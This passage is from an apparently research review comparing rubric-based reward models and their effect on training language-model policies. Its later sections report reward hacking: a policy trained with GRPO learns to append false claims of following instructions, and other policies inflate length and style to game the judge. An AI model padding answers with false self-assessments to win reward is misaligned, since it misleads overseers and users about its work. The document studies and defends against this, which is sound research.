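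SVR needs no human-written rubrics, but it does need a lot of human preference data. Sun and colleagues trained it on 36,591 preference pairs from HelpSteer3, which is also one of RubricBench's sources. They removed training examples that shared long word sequences with the benchmarks, but the training data and RubricBench may still reflect similar annotators and conventions.

A method can also match the accuracy of human rubrics without learning their criteria. SVR and the human rubrics gave different results on 307 of the 1,147 pairs, with SVR right on 152 and the human rubrics on 155. Both were wrong on only 42 pairs, compared with about 33 expected if their errors were independent, so the two methods seem to succeed for largely different reasons.

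The criteria that SVR selects also suggest that it doesn't reconstruct an expert's checklist for each task. Coding criteria account for just 32 of the 45,693 selections that Sun and colleagues report, yet SVR scored 83.4% on coding pairs. Using only the most important criterion for each prompt still gave 81.5% overall.

SVR may instead have learned general preferences that suit RubricBench. Many of the benchmark's worse answers are longer or more elaborate by design, so a criterion such as "avoid unrequested expansion" could work on many kinds of prompt. A judge that always picks the shorter answer would test this explanation, but Sun and colleagues' baselines don't include one. Across RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, SVR averaged 87.2%, and the same judge without a rubric averaged 87.0%. SVR scored 14 points higher than that judge on precise instruction following and 9 to 11 points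 lower on safety.

The disagreements also show that human rubrics can mislead a judge. One user wanted a short, polite email saying that they had no partners yet and would follow up later. The human rubric rewarded completeness, so the judge chose a long reply with topics the user hadn't requested. SVR's criteria favoured the short reply, which matched the label. The human rubric did better when a user asked for a polished version of a personal statement. It correctly required the revised text, whereas SVR chose a list of suggestions because it was well organised.

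### How far experts agree

An expert's rubric is one person's interpretation of the task, and another expert might write a different rubric. If experts disagree widely, a generated rubric that differs from the human-written one isn't necessarily worse.

The best measurement of agreement between experts is for preferences rather than rubrics. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts independently compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.43. It was higher for law (0.50) than for everyday life (0.37) or the arts (0.35).

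Experts seem to vary at least as much when they write their own rubrics. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three annotators wrote rubrics for the same business cases and graded the same answers. The rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and any two differed by an average of 3.6 criteria. Two annotators' scores for the same answer were within ten percentage points of each other only 46.7% of the time. That figure is rough because it comes from just ten assignments, or 30 pairs of scores.

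Experts may also assign poor weights to sound criteria. Aich and colleagues found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics tended to give more weight to less essential criteria. But a panel of five expert personas simulated by GPT-5.5 determined which criteria were essential, so the human experts were disagreeing with a model and may be right.

When people applied RubricBench's human-written rubrics, their verdicts matched the source datasets' preference labels 92% of the time. Those labels were recorded separately, so the rubrics reflect more than their writers' private opinions. Merging two annotators' work probably helped by removing the more personal criteria.

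Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the two annotators' original rubrics overlapped. Their agreement rates of 0.85 and 0.79 measure instead whether different models, or a model and a person, match criteria in the same way. Comparing the two original drafts would provide a baseline for the generated rubrics. The best generator's 54% would look respectable if one expert typically recovered only 60% of another's criteria, but poor if experts recovered 90%.

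## Results when the scores are used to train a model

Benchmarks test a reward model on existing answers. During training, the policy generates the answers, and they change as it is optimized for higher scores. The policy can drift towards answers that score too high because the rubric omits something or the judge makes a mistake, even if such answers are too rare in a benchmark to affect accuracy.

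### Why accuracy on fixed pairs may not carry over

Suppose a judge can't count words and treats any answer ending in "(28 words)" as 28 words long. Few benchmark answers end that way, so the flaw hardly lowers its benchmark accuracy. During training, a policy writes six answers to the autumn-leaves prompt, all over the 30-word limit, and one ends with that false count. The judge gives that answer a reward of 1 and the others 0. Under GRPO the mean reward is 0.17 and the standard deviation 0.37, so the answer with the false count gets an advantage of +2.24 and each of the others −0.45. Training then makes the false count more likely, so it appears in more of the next groups and receives more reward, which is usually called reward hacking.

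Fixed pairs can also fail to reveal that a rubric lacks a criterion. If a user asks for an answer in Spanish and both answers comply, a rubric can rank the better one higher without mentioning Spanish. When that rubric is used to train a policy, it does not lower the policy's score for starting to answer in English.

Liu and Wang found signs of this problem in ReVeR, whose rubric generator is trained first to imitate a teacher and then with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised ReVeR's average accuracy from 68.1% to 69.1%, but made its rubrics less like the expert ones in RubricBench. On instruction-following prompts, the rubrics' F1 score, which combines how many expert criteria they recovered with how few others they added, fell from 46.3 to 38.1. Many of the lost criteria were explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish. The generator received no reward when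 two answers tied, which encouraged it to replace yes-or-no rules with graded principles that break ties.

### Choosing the best of 16 answers

Best-of-N selection doesn't change the policy's weights, so the policy can't learn to exploit the reward model. But a larger N still gives the reward model more chances to choose a flawed answer. Liu and Wang sampled 16 answers per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the policy in most of the experiments below, and had each reward model choose one. The two tests, IFEval and MulDimIF, check whether answers obey explicit constraints. Some of these scores are calculated from the reported gains.

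| How the answer was chosen | IFEval | MulDimIF |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 75.3% | 49.2% |
| Strongest competing reward model, best of 16 | 81.4% | 55.2% |
| ReVeR, best of 16 | 85.1% | 60.3% |
| The benchmark's own checker, best of 16 | 89.9% | 69.5% |

The last row shows the highest score any selector could achieve with these answers. ReVeR obtained 67% of the possible gain on IFEval and 55% on MulDimIF, and with only four answers to choose from it beat every competitor choosing from 16. But these tests suit a judge that can run programs, and they don't show how well ReVeR would choose between answers that programs can't easily check, such as letters of condolence. Selection also takes a lot of computation, about 52,000 tokens per prompt for one rubric and 16 judgements if ReVeR writes as much as its teacher did.

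### Auto-Rubric and the effect of style control

C2 trains its rubric generator with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Several teams have also used DPO to train policies on pairs of answers labelled by a rubric-based judge. Basic DPO uses a set of answers fixed before training starts, so the policy has less opportunity to find new weaknesses in the judge.

Xie and colleagues used their learned rubric to label answers to prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the labels. The 70 preference pairs used to learn the rubric didn't train the policy directly. On Arena-Hard, a language model compares the policy's answers with those of an early GPT-4, which scores 50% by definition. The trained policy won 54.2% of the time, slightly less than the 55.1% for a policy trained with a Skywork reward model. After style control, a statistical adjustment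 for length and formatting, the Auto-Rubric policy won 57.0% of the time and the Skywork policy 50.3%.

Xie and colleagues conclude that training with the rubric made the policy's answers better, not just longer. However, the Skywork result comes from another paper, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025). Style control affects that paper's results very differently.

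| Policy, all from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Who measured it | Arena-Hard | With style control | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Viswanathan and colleagues | 51.3% | 42.8% | −8.5 |
| DPO, Skywork | Viswanathan and colleagues | 55.1% | 50.3% | −4.8 |
| DPO, checklists | Viswanathan and colleagues | 54.6% | 48.4% | −6.2 |
| Repeated DPO, checklists | Xu and colleagues | 51.1% | 54.6% | +3.5 |
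| Untrained | Liu and Wang | 52.9% | 53.1% | +0.2 |
| Untrained | Yang and colleagues | 51.9% | 53.4% | +1.5 |
| DPO, Auto-Rubric | Xie and colleagues | 54.2% | 57.0% | +2.8 |

The untrained policy scores about the same in every paper before style control, but with style control the later measurements are more than ten points higher. Because the policy is untrained, the difference probably comes from how the papers applied style control. Auto-Rubric's 57.0% is 14.2 points above the borrowed baseline but only 3.6 to 3.9 points above the later ones. Skywork gained 7.5 points over the baseline measured alongside it. If its style-controlled score also rose by ten points under the newer procedure, it would be about 60%, higher than Auto-Rubric's. This estimate is rough, but Auto-Rubric's 6.7-point lead over Skywork is not good evidence that the rubric produced a better policy.

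On AlpacaEval, a similar test that adjusts only for length, Auto-Rubric and Skywork performed about equally well. Auto-Rubric scored 42.8% before the adjustment and 42.2% after it, while Skywork scored 44.8% and 41.5%. A better control would be a policy trained on labels from the same judge without the rubric.

### Preference training with OpenRubrics and Rubric-ARM

OpenRubrics and Rubric-ARM, whose generators write a new rubric for each prompt, report a broader set of results. The IFEval scores below are averages of its four accuracy measures. InfoBench covers open-ended instructions, and WildBench uses difficult requests from real users. The policy is again Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and many of the baseline figures come from other work.

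| Source of preference labels | IFEval | InfoBench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, untrained policy | 77.3 | 78.1 | 48.7 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | – |
| Checklists from Viswanathan and colleagues | 78.6 | 84.1 | 50.5 |
| Rubric-RM (OpenRubrics) | 79.5 | 83.0 | 53.6 |
| Rubric-ARM | 80.4 | 83.7 | 53.7 |
| Rubric-ARM, repeated DPO | 80.8 | 85.0 | 55.7 |

Both rubric systems improved on the untrained policy in every column, but their margins over the best competitor are small. On InfoBench, the order of Rubric-RM and the checklist-trained policy is uncertain, because Liu, Xu and colleagues reran the checklist-trained policy and got 81.5 instead of the published 84.1. Rubric-RM falls between the two scores, 1.1 points below the published result and 1.5 points above the rerun.

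Rubric-ARM was 4.7 points more accurate than Rubric-RM at judging fixed answers, but one round of DPO with it improved the policy by only 0.9 points more than DPO with Rubric-RM on IFEval, 0.7 on InfoBench and 0.1 on WildBench. On medical questions, DPO with a science-trained version of Rubric-RM raised the policy's HealthBench score from 21.6 to 23.8, while DPO with a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 raised it to 22.7.

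In repeated DPO, the updated policy generates new answers and the reward model labels them for another round of training. With Rubric-ARM as the reward model, this raised the average over the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measures from 51.7% to 53.4%. With checklists, the average rose by a similar 1.9 points, so the improvement isn't specific to rubrics. But the checklist method's WildBench score fell by 0.8 points, so further rounds don't always help.

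### From Rubrics as Rewards to better rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues reported an early success with reinforcement learning in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). On a subset of HealthBench, their best policy trained with prompt-specific rubrics scored 0.3194, 28% higher than the 0.2489 scored by a policy trained on a single overall rating per answer. But HealthBench also scores answers against written criteria, which may favour a policy trained to satisfy such criteria.

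*Rubrics on Trial* tests rubric rewards on benchmarks that compare whole answers. Yang and colleagues trained three policies with GRPO, again on WildChat prompts. GPT-4.1-mini checked each answer against a rubric, and the reward was the share of criteria the answer met. The rubrics differed between runs but the checking model stayed the same, so differences in the results are more likely to come from the rubrics than in comparisons of complete systems.

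| Policy and test | Untrained | Rubrics written in one pass | ChaseTail | Rubrics on Trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Arena-Hard with style control | 27.6% | 29.5% | 31.9% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard with style control | 53.4% | 55.2% | 55.8% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard with style control | 72.2% | 73.6% | 73.7% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, AlpacaEval with length control | 16.7% | 18.8% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
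| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval with length control | 29.1% | 31.9% | 35.7% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval with length control | 40.2% | 42.2% | 43.7% | 44.0% |

ChaseTail, an earlier method, also revises its rubrics. On fixed answers, the one-pass rubrics were right 71.1% of the time, ChaseTail's 76.0% and those from Rubrics on Trial 79.2%. The trained policies ranked in the same order in every row, so accuracy helped predict training results when only the rubrics changed. With two other rubric methods included, Rubrics on Trial was best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

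On AlpacaEval, Rubrics on Trial raised the 7-billion-parameter policy's win rate by 19.3 points before length control and 9.5 points after it, so much of the unadjusted gain comes from longer answers. Yang and colleagues evaluated the policies with GPT-4.1, which is separate from the model that supplied the rewards but closely related to it. If the two models share a preference, a policy that learned to exploit it during training could also score well in the evaluation.

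### One reward model, two training methods

Liu and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four rubric rewards, using both DPO and GRPO with each. The policy scores below are averages over IFEval, MulDimIF, Arena-Hard and IFBench, another test of instruction following. Before this training, the policy averages 53.9.

| Reward model | Accuracy on fixed pairs | Policy after DPO | Policy after GRPO |
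|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM | 63.9% | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 66.3% | 55.5 | 51.8 |
| ReVeR, imitation only | 68.1% | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| ReVeR, with reinforcement learning for the generator | 69.1% | 57.4 | 57.4 |

ReVeR gave the best policy with both GRPO and DPO. Its extra generator training improved results under GRPO and slightly worsened them under DPO, but both differences are under one point and the team trained each policy only once.

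Training a policy with GRPO on Rubric-ARM's scores lowered its IFEval average from 77.0 to 73.8 and its MulDimIF accuracy from 51.7% to 39.3%, even though Rubric-ARM is more accurate than Rubric-RM. Training with DPO and the same reward model raised both scores.

This conflicts with the original Rubric-ARM results. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, GRPO raised the same policy's IFEval average from 77.3 to 81.0 with Rubric-ARM supplying the reward, compared with 78.4 with RM-R1. Both experiments used the same kind of reward. The policy writes one reference answer using its most likely wording, then samples others. Rubric-ARM compares each sample with the reference once in each order, and the sample earns half a point for each win. Liu and Wang also helped to develop Rubric-ARM, so unfamiliarity with it probably doesn't explain the conflict. Different training prompts or settings might, or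 an unlucky run.

Answer length accounts for much of the apparent gain even in Xu and colleagues' more favourable experiment. GRPO with Rubric-ARM raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 22.7 points, from 33.5% to 56.2%, but the length-controlled win rate rose by only 8.6 points.

### A policy that vouches for its own answers

Liu and Wang examined the answers to find out why the policy had got worse. After GRPO with Rubric-ARM, the policy ended 133 of its 541 IFEval answers with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of these included an explicit claim to have followed the instructions. Before training, it ended ten answers this way and made one such claim.

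| Policy | Claims of compliance, IFEval (541 answers) | Claims of compliance, MulDimIF (1,200 answers) | Capitalisation constraints failed, MulDimIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1 | 14 | 4% |
| GRPO, Rubric-RM | 1 | 47 | 34% |
| GRPO, Rubric-ARM | 56 | 228 | 63% |
| GRPO, ReVeR, imitation only | 2 | 20 | 7% |
| GRPO, ReVeR, with generator training | 2 | 25 | 4% |

The added text often broke the prompt's constraints. IFEval has a strict score and a loose one, which also accepts an answer if it passes without its first line, its last line or its Markdown emphasis. For this policy, the share of prompts with every constraint met rose from 63.4% under the strict score to 75.4% under the loose one. For the untrained policy, it rose by only 2.4 points. Many of the trained policy's answers evidently would have met every constraint without an added heading or closing remark. For the autumn-leaves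 prompt, a correct 28-word explanation would break the 30-word limit if the policy added "This explanation stays within 30 words."

The policy that followed instructions worst had the highest Arena-Hard score of any policy in the paper. It won 62.0% of its comparisons and still ranked first after style control, with 55.6%. A team that relied on Arena-Hard alone would have chosen it. IFEval exposed the failure because it used programs to check the constraints, for example by counting words, so an answer's claims about its own length didn't affect the result.

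Liu and Wang describe the pattern as consistent with reward hacking, but they don't directly test whether claims of compliance sway Rubric-ARM's verdicts, for example by adding one to an otherwise unchanged answer. The claims might instead be a side effect of a general preference for summaries and headings. The policy trained with Rubric-RM rarely claimed compliance on IFEval but also failed a third of the capitalisation constraints, so false claims can't be the only problem.

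The difference between DPO and GRPO is consistent with the policy exploiting the judge during training. For DPO, the team drew eight answers per prompt from the untrained policy, which almost never made such claims, so the judge had little chance to reward them. Under GRPO, each rewarded claim could lead to more such claims in later answers. But the two methods also used different losses and settings, so the comparison doesn't prove that the policy exploited the judge.

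### Making the reward harder to exploit

ReVeR's main protection is to run a program whenever a criterion can be computed. It also instructs the judge to fail an answer on any required property for which the judge has too little evidence. The policies trained with ReVeR made hardly any claims of compliance on IFEval, and their average scores there rose. However, a program can't check whether a letter is tactful. The policies' style also drifted under GRPO, though far less than with Rubric-ARM. The share of their answers that opened with a heading or bold line more than doubled under GRPO but rose only slightly under DPO.

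Unnecessary criteria give a policy another way to raise its score. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a rubric has one criterion for the correct answer, Canberra, and two for style. With equal weights, a correct answer that ignores the style criteria scores 1/3, while a wrong answer in the required style scores 2/3, so a policy could gain more from style than from accuracy. The editing tests in *Rubrics on Trial* are designed to reject such criteria.

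Developers can also update the rubric as the policy changes. OnlineRubrics, a method from Rezaei and colleagues (2025), generates criteria during training from the policy's answers. In principle, the rubric can then penalise a new way of exploiting it soon after it appears. The results quoted by Xu and colleagues suggest that the method doesn't reliably prevent a policy from raising its score by writing longer answers. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with OnlineRubrics had a win rate of 55.0% without length control, up from 33.5% before this training. With length control, its win rate was 30.4%, down from 36.2%.

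These figures come from different papers and include no matching run with a fixed rubric, so updating the criteria may have reduced the problem without removing it. A direct test would train two copies of the same policy, one with a fixed rubric and one with an updated one, and compare them using programs and human readers that were not used to compute the reward.
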